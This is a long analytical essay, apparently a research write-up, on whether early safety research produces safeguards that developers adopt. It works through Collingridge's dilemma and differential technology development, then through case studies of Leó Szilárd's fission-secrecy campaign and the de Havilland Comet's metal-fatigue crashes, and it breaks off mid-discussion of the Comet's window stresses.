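# Can research on a new technology produce useful safeguards, and will developers adopt them?

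## The sceptical case and what would count against it

People who study the safety of a new technology often begin before it is finished, hoping to have safeguards ready in time. Physicists worried about atomic bombs before anyone had built a reactor. Molecular biologists wrote rules for genetic engineering when the technique was only a few years old, and researchers were studying how to control advanced AI long before chatbots became popular. Sceptics reply that such work rarely pays off, and they give several reasons.

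A safeguard is any device, design feature, procedure or rule meant to prevent or limit harm from a technology, such as a seat belt or a laboratory's rule about sealed cabinets. The developer is whoever builds the technology and decides what goes into it. The adopter is whoever must use the safeguard. The two are often the same company, but not always. For example, a car maker fits the seat belt, but the driver has to fasten it.

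### Four separate doubts

The anticipation doubt is that safety research cannot foresee how a technology will develop, so early work will not fit it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expressed a version of this doubt when he compared such work to asking for a safe turbojet before anyone had invented the turbojet. The application doubt is that even a sound safeguard is hard to build into the real technology at an acceptable cost. The adoption doubt, which concerns developers' motives, is that they will ignore, delay or weaken available safeguards. The performance doubt is that safeguards may still fail in practice after developers adopt them.

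Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Engineers may accurately foresee a hazard and design a cheap, effective device that no manufacturer will install, or a whole industry may install a device that does nothing. AI companies are a current example of how adopting safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, a summary of findings by an international panel. But outsiders find it hard to verify that the companies follow these frameworks, and sophisticated attacks can still defeat the protections against misuse. The number of published frameworks therefore doesn't measure whether companies follow them or how well the protections work.

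The burden of proof is lopsided. To be right about a particular safeguard, a sceptic needs only one of the doubts to hold.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known sceptical argument comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology, and that they can seldom do both at once. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

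*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing it would mean changing many of them too.

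The first half of the dilemma is the anticipation doubt. The second half combines the application and adoption doubts. Adding a safeguard to a technology already in use (a retrofit) is expensive, and the people who profit from the technology as it stands will resist changes to it. The dilemma doesn't cover the performance doubt, because someone could act early and at low cost and still install a safeguard that fails.

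Collingridge thought control was possible even though forecasting was hopeless, so he advised people to make choices they could undo. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. He called the expense of the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody can estimate it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. For example, many small power stations make it easier to change plans than a few giant ones that take years to build and need special infrastructure, but they give up economies of scale.

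He also described how planners talk themselves out of such flexibility. When energy planners fear a shortage, they forecast generous growth in demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct.

Barnett (2026) gives similar advice on current AI policy in *The Closing Window*, urging governments to act soon so that they can still restrain AI development later if they want to. The spread of hardware, better algorithms or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model could take that ability away, and governments might not notice when they had lost it. Barnett expects the necessary steps to cost relatively little today.

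That last estimate matters because cost is the weakest point of Collingridge's remedy. Croy, a philosopher, points out that flexibility is expensive and that a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. That decision depends on how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought nobody could know early on. If engineers in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have priced a system for monitoring it either. The advice to keep options open does not settle much, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and developers would need a forecast to know which ones anybody will want. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This seems right, since one can see that a small plant is easier to abandon than a large one, but it does not show that the flexibility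 is worth the extra cost.

Croy's own proposal is more modest. Some of the designs under development should always be easy to correct, and the weight given to those designs should depend on how well people can predict the technology's consequences. This varies from case to case. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the petrol car in 1908.

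Genus and Stirling complain that most writers who cite Collingridge stop at the dilemma and neglect his remedies, but they also find gaps in the remedies. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it, yet he never explained who counts as affected, or how they could prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small, reversible steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast and sweeping action. And his talk of "control" suggests operating a machine, whereas Genus and Stirling see a political struggle. This last criticism matters most for the doubt about adoption, because a technology can be easy to change and still stay as it is if nobody with the power to change it wants to.

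The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, reports that most successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. Regulators who faced a new industrial process still knew what sulphur or soot does. Even then, they often imposed controls late, for example after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The worst fights followed the discovery of a new way of doing harm, as when chemists in the 1970s found that chlorofluorocarbons, until then thought benign, could destroy the ozone layer. Loosely defined technologies, among which the article counts AI, are also hard to regulate because their risks depend on how people decide to use them.

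A further reply to the doubt about anticipation is that institutions can prepare for surprises without predicting them. Nordmann argues this in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, using the example of firefighters who train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant without forecasting that one will. Nordmann also argues that straining to imagine the future can blind people to the present. Fracking, an old idea, caught energy policymakers off guard because they were watching for scientific breakthroughs. The argument works well for hazards with precedents, such as plane crashes and reactor fires, but it is less help to someone designing a safeguard against a kind of failure that has never happened.

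### Differential technology development

The policy usually called differential technology development assumes that people can overcome these doubts often enough to matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 as a way to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg divides the protective technologies into those that modify the dangerous one (carbon capture at a coal plant), those that defend against it without changing it, and those that replace it. His example of a replacement that people deliberately sped up is solar power. The price of a solar module fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, so persistent early investment helped an uncompetitive product become a rival to fossil fuels.

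Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, write that the policy requires someone who can anticipate a technology's effects and someone who can change the order in which technologies arrive. They think both are sometimes possible. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, kept both requirements when they renamed the idea. Adopters must also use the protective technology once it exists, and good timing alone will not ensure that they do.

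Sandberg admits that anticipation can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough to watch its effects. For example, in the first case, anyone who knew how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones could tell that a nuclear bomb would be worse than an ordinary one.

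Even with good foresight, people disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, arguing that it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count superintelligence as a protective technology. The policy has gained followers regardless. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a forum post, connects it with the "defensive acceleration" that the programmer Vitalik Buterin advocates and with OpenAI's work on biological defence.

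### How the doubts compound

If a safeguard must succeed at all four of the stages in doubt to do any good, and has a 50% chance at each, its chance of helping is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. With an 80% chance at each stage, its chance of helping is still only about 41%. A sceptic can therefore accept that each stage will probably go well and still expect most safeguards to fail.

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if each is the chance of success *given* that the earlier stages succeeded, and success at one stage often makes the next more likely. For example, a safeguard that fits the technology closely tends to be cheaper to build in, which gives developers less reason to refuse it. In the extreme case, where all four stages succeed or fail together and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is also 50%. Dividing a process into many stages and giving each a moderate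 probability can also make almost any outcome look improbable, an error that forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy. The 6% is therefore an illustration of how the doubts can combine, not an estimate of how often safety research succeeds.

The sceptical case weakens as the number of independent efforts grows. If ten independent efforts each have a 6.25% chance of helping, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9375 to the tenth power, or about 52%, so there is about a 48% chance that at least one helps. Sandberg makes the related point that a good project needs only one willing funder, so if several funders judge separately, it can still get funded even when each of them is wrong most of the time.

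Real efforts are not independent, however. Researchers in a field read the same papers and expect the same kind of machine, so if they are wrong, all their efforts fail. A few developers may decide whether any proposal is adopted, and ten designs may rely on one component with a hidden flaw. Suppose the ten efforts share a single guess about the technology's form, with an even chance of being right, and are independent in everything else. The chance that at least one helps drops from 48% to about 37%. If they also depend on a single developer's decision about whether to adopt anything, it drops to about 24%. If they share every risk, ten efforts have the same 6% chance as one. Ten teams with different guesses and different customers are therefore more useful than ten versions of one idea.

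### What would count as evidence

The test of the anticipation doubt is what happened to the early work once the technology took shape. The doubt is weaker if builders still use that work and stronger if they discarded it and started again. The early work must have depended on predictions about the future, though. A measure shows little about foresight if people would have taken it anyway for other reasons, or if its designers had plenty of feedback, meaning information gained before the worst outcome about whether the safeguard works.

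Past attempts to prevent distant problems usually had some feedback. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covered 20 leads on such attempts, made a decade or more in advance. A researcher scored them on criteria that Alexander Berger had proposed. None was a clear case of people solving a severe and complex problem decades ahead without feedback or wide scientific support. Even cases that seemed at first to lack feedback usually had some. For example, Swiss planners who fortified the Alps could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked. The survey took only about half an hour per case, and its scores were subjective. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be abundant and AI researchers will get it too, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little.

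Engineering and financial evidence can test the doubt about application by showing what a safeguard costs, how much performance the technology loses, and whether anyone can retrofit it. A safeguard that works in the lab but makes the product too slow or heavy to sell supports the doubt, while one that manufacturers can add cheaply to units already in service counts strongly against it. Sandberg cites a saying among security engineers that protection should be "built in, not bolt-on", and thinks that safety technologies often end up useless when they arrive late in a project. He also cites a more hopeful observation from the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, that technical fixes succeed most often when they improve a standard piece of technology that already exists. On that view, an early safeguard is at a disadvantage, because there is no standard technology yet for it to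 improve.

Adoption should be judged by whether developers take up a safeguard without compulsion and how long it takes to come into general use. The years should be counted from when the safeguard works, since developers can hardly be blamed for not adopting an undeveloped idea. The sceptics are wrong about developers who adopt it quickly and voluntarily, but right about those who wait for a law, even if the safeguard eventually spreads. A voluntary commitment, a developer's public promise to apply a safeguard that no law requires, falls somewhere between. It is evidence of willingness, and becomes evidence of adoption when the developer keeps it to its own disadvantage.

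To test the doubt about performance, researchers can compare a safeguard's measured failure rate with the rate its designers promised. A lock that fails once in a hundred attempts is good enough if its designers promised that rate, but falls far short if they promised one in a million. If no figure is stated in advance, a safeguard's defenders can call almost any result a success. Where someone is trying to defeat the safeguard, the rate has to come from tests against determined attackers, because ordinary use will make the safeguard look more reliable than it is. For the rarest disasters, there may be no failure rate to measure.

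### Two traps in reading history

A technology with no accidents may have had excellent safeguards, or it may never have been dangerous. Before the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island started a new particle accelerator, some experts asked whether its collisions could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought the idea absurd. Experts studied the question, and the laboratory went ahead without disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows two readings of such cases: the assessment may have been sound, or it may have been a ritual before a gamble that happened to succeed. If the hazard was imaginary, a careless assessment would have had the same outcome. A clean record is therefore evidence about a safeguard only when there is separate evidence that the hazard was real, such as accidents elsewhere or a laboratory demonstration.

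The other trap is to undercount the safeguards that worked. Disasters lead to inquiries and archives, and often become famous, so they are easier to find than disasters that somebody prevented. Successful protections also tend to become part of normal engineering, and people then stop thinking of them as safety research. Anyone who collects well-known cases will therefore find too many failures and become more sceptical than the full record would justify.

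If there have been no accidents, the safeguard may have worked or it may never have been needed. Smaller events are therefore more useful evidence, such as a fault that began but went no further, or an accident at a factory that hadn't installed the device. Some industries record such events. Civil aviation keeps detailed records of failures that kill nobody, so researchers can find evidence there that a safeguard works.

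## Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler took power, began thinking about atomic bombs five years before the discovery of nuclear fission, the process that makes them work. As a safeguard, he wanted physicists outside Germany to stop publishing results that could help German scientists build a bomb.

### What he foresaw

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) strikes a nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons that strike other nuclei. If each nucleus sets off one other, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. If each sets off two, the number of nuclei reacting doubles at every step, and after about 80 doublings it equals the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Reactors and atomic bombs both rely on fission, in which a heavy nucleus, such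 as that of uranium, splits after absorbing a neutron. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938.

Szilárd thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, and he reasoned that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could release energy on an industrial scale. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 without knowing whether any element would do this.

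The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found most of it confused. In Szilárd's main scheme, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron, which beryllium then absorbs, emitting another pair. Nobody had observed such a pair. Even if the scheme had worked, each round would have released about a hundredth of the energy of fission, and the reaction would not have grown. Szilárd also suggested that beryllium might emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction uses up energy. A passage he cut from an early draft came closer, since it described chains of single neutrons and named uranium and thorium. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor a working reactor, and that physicists in 1934 were reasonable to ignore it. A commenter on the blog objected that Ernest Rutherford had proposed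 multiple neutrons in 1920, so Szilárd's assumption that they existed looked less odd then than it does now.

Szilárd understood the consequences of a nuclear chain reaction much better than its mechanism. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, his patent amendments of summer 1934 already covered explosives and critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction.

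### The secret patent

A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law allowed inventors to assign weapons patents to the Crown and keep them secret. Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd did not expect a patent to stop the Germans but hoped the officials who had to examine it would become interested and pay for research.

Szilárd explained his ideas at the army's research department in Woolwich on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later the Director of Artillery, Coombes (1935), replied that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". In February 1936 Szilárd approached the Admiralty, with a supporting letter from Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Szilárd warned of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, and the Admiralty agreed to keep the patent secret.

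The Admiralty kept the patent secret until 1949, although the design it described could not work. That year Perrin (1949), an official in Britain's atomic energy division, told Szilárd that the patent seemed to depend on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and that it would be legally invalid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Grace, concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor alerted the military to it.

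On 21 December 1938, Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. When he heard about fission a few weeks later, he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal. Wellerstein thinks the main benefit of the early work was that Szilárd, unlike his colleagues, did not have to catch up.

### The campaign of 1939

Szilárd's plan for secrecy also predated the discovery of fission. In 1935 he proposed to Lindemann that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected Szilárd of wanting to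 make money from his patents, and considered secrecy alien to science.

After the discovery of fission, the urgent question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. Szilárd later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he took it to mean preparing for one.

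On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to attempt the same measurement. Szilárd said he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy, so the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They submitted their papers on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then argued against publishing, and Fermi, who was outvoted, asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. When Fermi learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left. Szilárd disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determined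 whether a chain reaction was possible.

At the end of March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Physicists would therefore have much less to lose personally by keeping quiet, and support came quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible and that anyone could hide important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and Szilárd's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*.

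Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and with it the funding for work on nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already announced their discovery. Weart notes that they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

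Columbia then gave up on secrecy too. George Pegram, who headed the physics department, decided in favour of publication partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and took this as proof that they had leaked. In fact, Szilárd himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Paul Harteck in Hamburg told the military authorities that the new physics would probably make a new explosive possible. Germany might well have started research anyway, since German chemists had discovered fission, but the paper seems to have determined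 when it did.

### Silence in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939, but Americans mostly kept publishing. When Szilárd asked the American government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilárd had already withheld his own paper on reactor design, and he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper on how a reactor might turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Szilárd persuaded Turner to delay it by implying that there was an official secrecy scheme, which did not yet exist. On 15 June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published the first step of the same process in the *Physical Review*. Scientists as far away as Britain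 protested the publication.

The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently become chair of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit, as the German army was defeating France, that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

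The censorship did not stop Germans from having the same ideas. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German project on how to get energy from ordinary uranium, possibly before he had seen the Berkeley paper, and in 1941 Fritz Houtermans reported on the use of the element that Turner had predicted. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the censorship also tipped off Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists, who noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect and pressed Moscow harder.

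### Did the graphite secret matter?

The usual evidence that secrecy worked is the case of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilárd's side. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded from his own measurements that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

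*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much harder to believe. The dispute is over carbon's capture cross section, a measure in millibarns of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was below 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite and, after subtracting the effect of the impurities he found in its ash, estimated 7.5 ± 1 for pure carbon. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put pure carbon at about 3.2 and Bothe's graphite at 7.7. Most of the difference came from boron, a strong absorber, much of which had escaped when Bothe burned the graphite to get the ash.

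Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical. The American graphites measured between 4.1 and 5.5 after the same correction. The best came from an unusually pure petroleum coke that an American company had found in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

The Germans would also have learned less from the secret figure than it might seem. Fermi and Anderson's value of 3.0 probably resulted from errors in their method, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 in a 1939 report to the German army. An American measurement might have led Bothe to suspect his sample sooner, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The army acknowledged the impurity in its February 1942 review but still rejected graphite, because it judged purer carbon practically impossible to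 make.

MIRI similarly concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein sees a more lasting effect on institutions, because the physicists' system of review gradually became the wartime government's secrecy regime.

Szilárd was trying to slow Germany's nuclear programme and start an American one, not to prevent nuclear weapons altogether. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German bombs and, as AI Impacts describes it, suggested that America pursue such weapons. He also used secrecy as a bargaining tool. Early in 1940 he and Einstein let the government know that he would publish his reactor paper unless officials took some action. Wellerstein thinks the Einstein letter did little to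 speed up the bomb and that a British report of 1941 mattered more.

### How unusual was Szilárd?

In its survey, AI Impacts used Alexander Berger's criteria, which include six features that make an effort to avert a danger look unlikely to succeed. Some people have suggested that AI safety research has all six. Szilárd's attempt at secrecy has most of them.

| Feature | Meaning | Szilárd's efforts |
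|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The danger is unlike earlier ones | Yes |
| Low scientific concern | Respected scientists are not very worried | Yes, until 1939 |
| Complex prediction | The forecast is complicated | Yes; it required physics that nobody had discovered |
| Specific solution | The response has little other use | Mostly; the patent might also have attracted research money |
| Low feedback | There is one attempt, with little chance to learn | Partly |
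| Early action | Work starts fifteen or more years before the expected event | Uncertain; the patent came 11 years before the bomb and the campaign six |

Feedback is harder to judge than the other features. Szilárd learned a lot about whether physicists would cooperate, and he improved his plan after each refusal. But he learned almost nothing about whether secrecy was holding Germany back, because the evidence was in German reports that the Allies captured only after the war.

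In the 2020 survey by AI Impacts, the researcher Rick Korzekwa scored the 20 leads from 0 to 10 on these six features and on the severity of the threat. He could not score one lead, a 2006 conference on encryption that quantum computers cannot break. He then took a weighted average, giving years of warning a weight of 20, lack of feedback 10, complexity 5, novelty 3 and the other three criteria 2 each. Years of warning and lack of feedback therefore made up about two-thirds of the total weight.

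For comparison, Korzekwa scored Szilárd's case, which got 7.24, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which got 5.70. The best new lead, early warnings about antibiotic resistance, got 7.11. Korzekwa thought six cases deserved further study, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and preparations for solar storms.

The ranking is too uncertain to rely on heavily. More than half of the leads could have outscored Szilárd on Korzekwa's own high estimates. A half-hour review can also easily go wrong. The top lead is Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about penicillin resistance, supposedly made more than 20 years before the first documented cases, but doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the 1940s.

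On a scale where 10 meant almost no feedback, the cases in the survey averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. The survey covers only other dangers, so it cannot show whether AI is unusual in lacking feedback. People may also be more willing to start work, and more likely to be remembered for it, when they can see whether they are making progress, which would make feedback look more common than it is.

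Szilárd's case counts partly against the anticipation doubt. He foresaw the chain reaction, the bomb and its importance in war. His mistakes about the physics did not undermine his plan for secrecy, which, unlike his patent, did not depend on them. The case also counts against the application doubt, since holding back a paper took little effort and the journals found a way to protect the authors' credit. It strongly supports the adoption doubt, because one refusal was enough to defeat the plan in 1939 and Americans adopted it fully only when France was falling. The Soviet reaction gives some support to the performance doubt, but that doubt remains largely untested for Germany, which lacked the graphite to exploit the best-known secret.

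## The Comet airliner and learning safety from accidents

Szilárd tried to control a technology that nobody had built. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is too early to do the same for human-level AI. In June 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make such AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet by then, he said in remarks that TechSpot reprinted, and turbojets later became extremely reliable. (The British engineer Frank Whittle did apply for a patent on one in January 1930, but he did not run an engine until 1937.)

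The alternative is to build the technology, find out how it fails and refine it. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun argued that airliners became safe this way, through decades of fine tuning by specialists, and that imagining ways for a turbojet to explode takes much less skill than designing one that won't. He also said it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made airliners safe. In the same interview LeCun proposed a safeguard for a machine that did not exist yet, an AI system whose design prevents it from producing output that breaks certain fixed rules.

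LeCun has since left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, and his view has not softened. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" on the subject. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), he expects machines to match people in every field eventually, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. In terms of his comparison between AI and the turbojet, then, the turbojet has not yet been invented. He returned to the comparison in Seoul in October 2026, saying that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also expects AI to advance gradually, with no sudden leap to a system that could dominate people, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

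### Metal fatigue and the pressurised cabin

The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good test of the comparison because its makers believed in testing and did more of it than the law required. De Havilland, a British manufacturer, began designing it in 1946, and it entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. To carry a worthwhile load at jet speeds, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft kept its cabin at roughly the pressure found at 8,000 feet. Each square inch of the cabin wall held back 8.25 pounds of pressure, about 50% more than in other airliners.

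Metal fatigue can make metal break under a load it has already carried thousands of times. A tiny crack starts where the stress is high, often at a hole or a corner, and grows a little each time the load returns, until the remaining metal breaks. Metal under higher stress breaks after fewer repetitions. An aircraft's cabin swells slightly as it climbs and shrinks as it descends, so each flight is one repetition. A cabin that could hold a steady pressure for years may therefore burst after a few thousand flights.

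British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent damage, and designers had to ensure that the metal would not reach its full strength below twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed for 2½ times the working pressure and tested two large cabin sections to twice the working pressure. It also pressurised the front section about 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company and the regulator both believed that a cabin unharmed by twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

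By then several transport aircraft had suffered early fatigue failures in their wings, so designers tested wings for fatigue. Nobody realised until about mid-1952 that cabins might need the same tests, and the Comet was already carrying passengers. A draft rule for military transports in October 1952 called for 10,000 repeated loadings, and a civil proposal in June 1953 raised the number to 15,000.

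De Havilland responded in July 1953 by returning to its front test section and repeatedly applying the working pressure. The section withstood about 18,000 applications before the skin failed at the corner of a window. (*De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives 16,000.) The margin looked ample, since the company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its working life and none had yet made more than about 800.

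### Two aircraft lost in three months

On 10 January 1954, the Comet that had flown the first passenger service left Rome for London. A radio message from its crew broke off, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its cabin had passed a test at 1⅓ times the working pressure.

The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet passenger services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator listed everything that might have gone wrong, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, fatigue in the wings and faulty window panels. It thought an engine fire was the most likely cause. Engineers modified the aircraft to deal with the suspected causes, but they made no change for fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 loadings had ruled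 it out. The regulator's chairman wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause".

Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, also while climbing out of Rome, killing all 21 people on board. It had made only 900 pressurised flights. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

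### The water tank at Farnborough

Ten days after the Naples accident, Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory at Farnborough, ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. Workers built a steel tank 112 feet long around a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. TIME's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how the wings stuck out through rubber seals. Engineers filled both the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more into the cabin to imitate a climb, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. Water barely compresses, so a cabin that fails under it tears without much violence, and engineers can see where the tear began. A cabin filled with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

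The cabin failed after another 1,830 simulated flights, making 3,060 in all. The tear began at the corner of a window, and the metal there showed signs of fatigue. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department, estimated that the cabin would have lasted only about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank test didn't reproduce vibration or the stresses of take-off and landing.

Meanwhile, the Royal Navy was searching the seabed off Elba with underwater television, which no one had used for such a search before. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft. Investigators at Farnborough worked out where missing pieces of the cabin might have landed, and an Italian fishing boat trawled up a roof panel containing two aerial windows. The cabin had split there first, and experts found fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a window corner.

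Walter Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, was a witness and was not wholly convinced by the fatigue explanation. He said that if 3,000 flights was a typical life, it would be odd for two aircraft to fail at around 1,000. Walker replied that under high stress the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine, and the lives of these three aircraft differed by a factor of just over three. Tye could not suggest another cause. The court attributed the Elba accident to fatigue. It reached no firm conclusion about the Naples accident, where searchers had recovered very little wreckage, and said only that the same cause was at least possible.

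### Why the earlier test gave the wrong answer

Farnborough's engineers measured the strain near the window corners and estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches. At double pressure, the stress at the edge should have reached 86,000 and broken the alloy, which had a breaking strength of about 65,000, yet the company's test section had survived.

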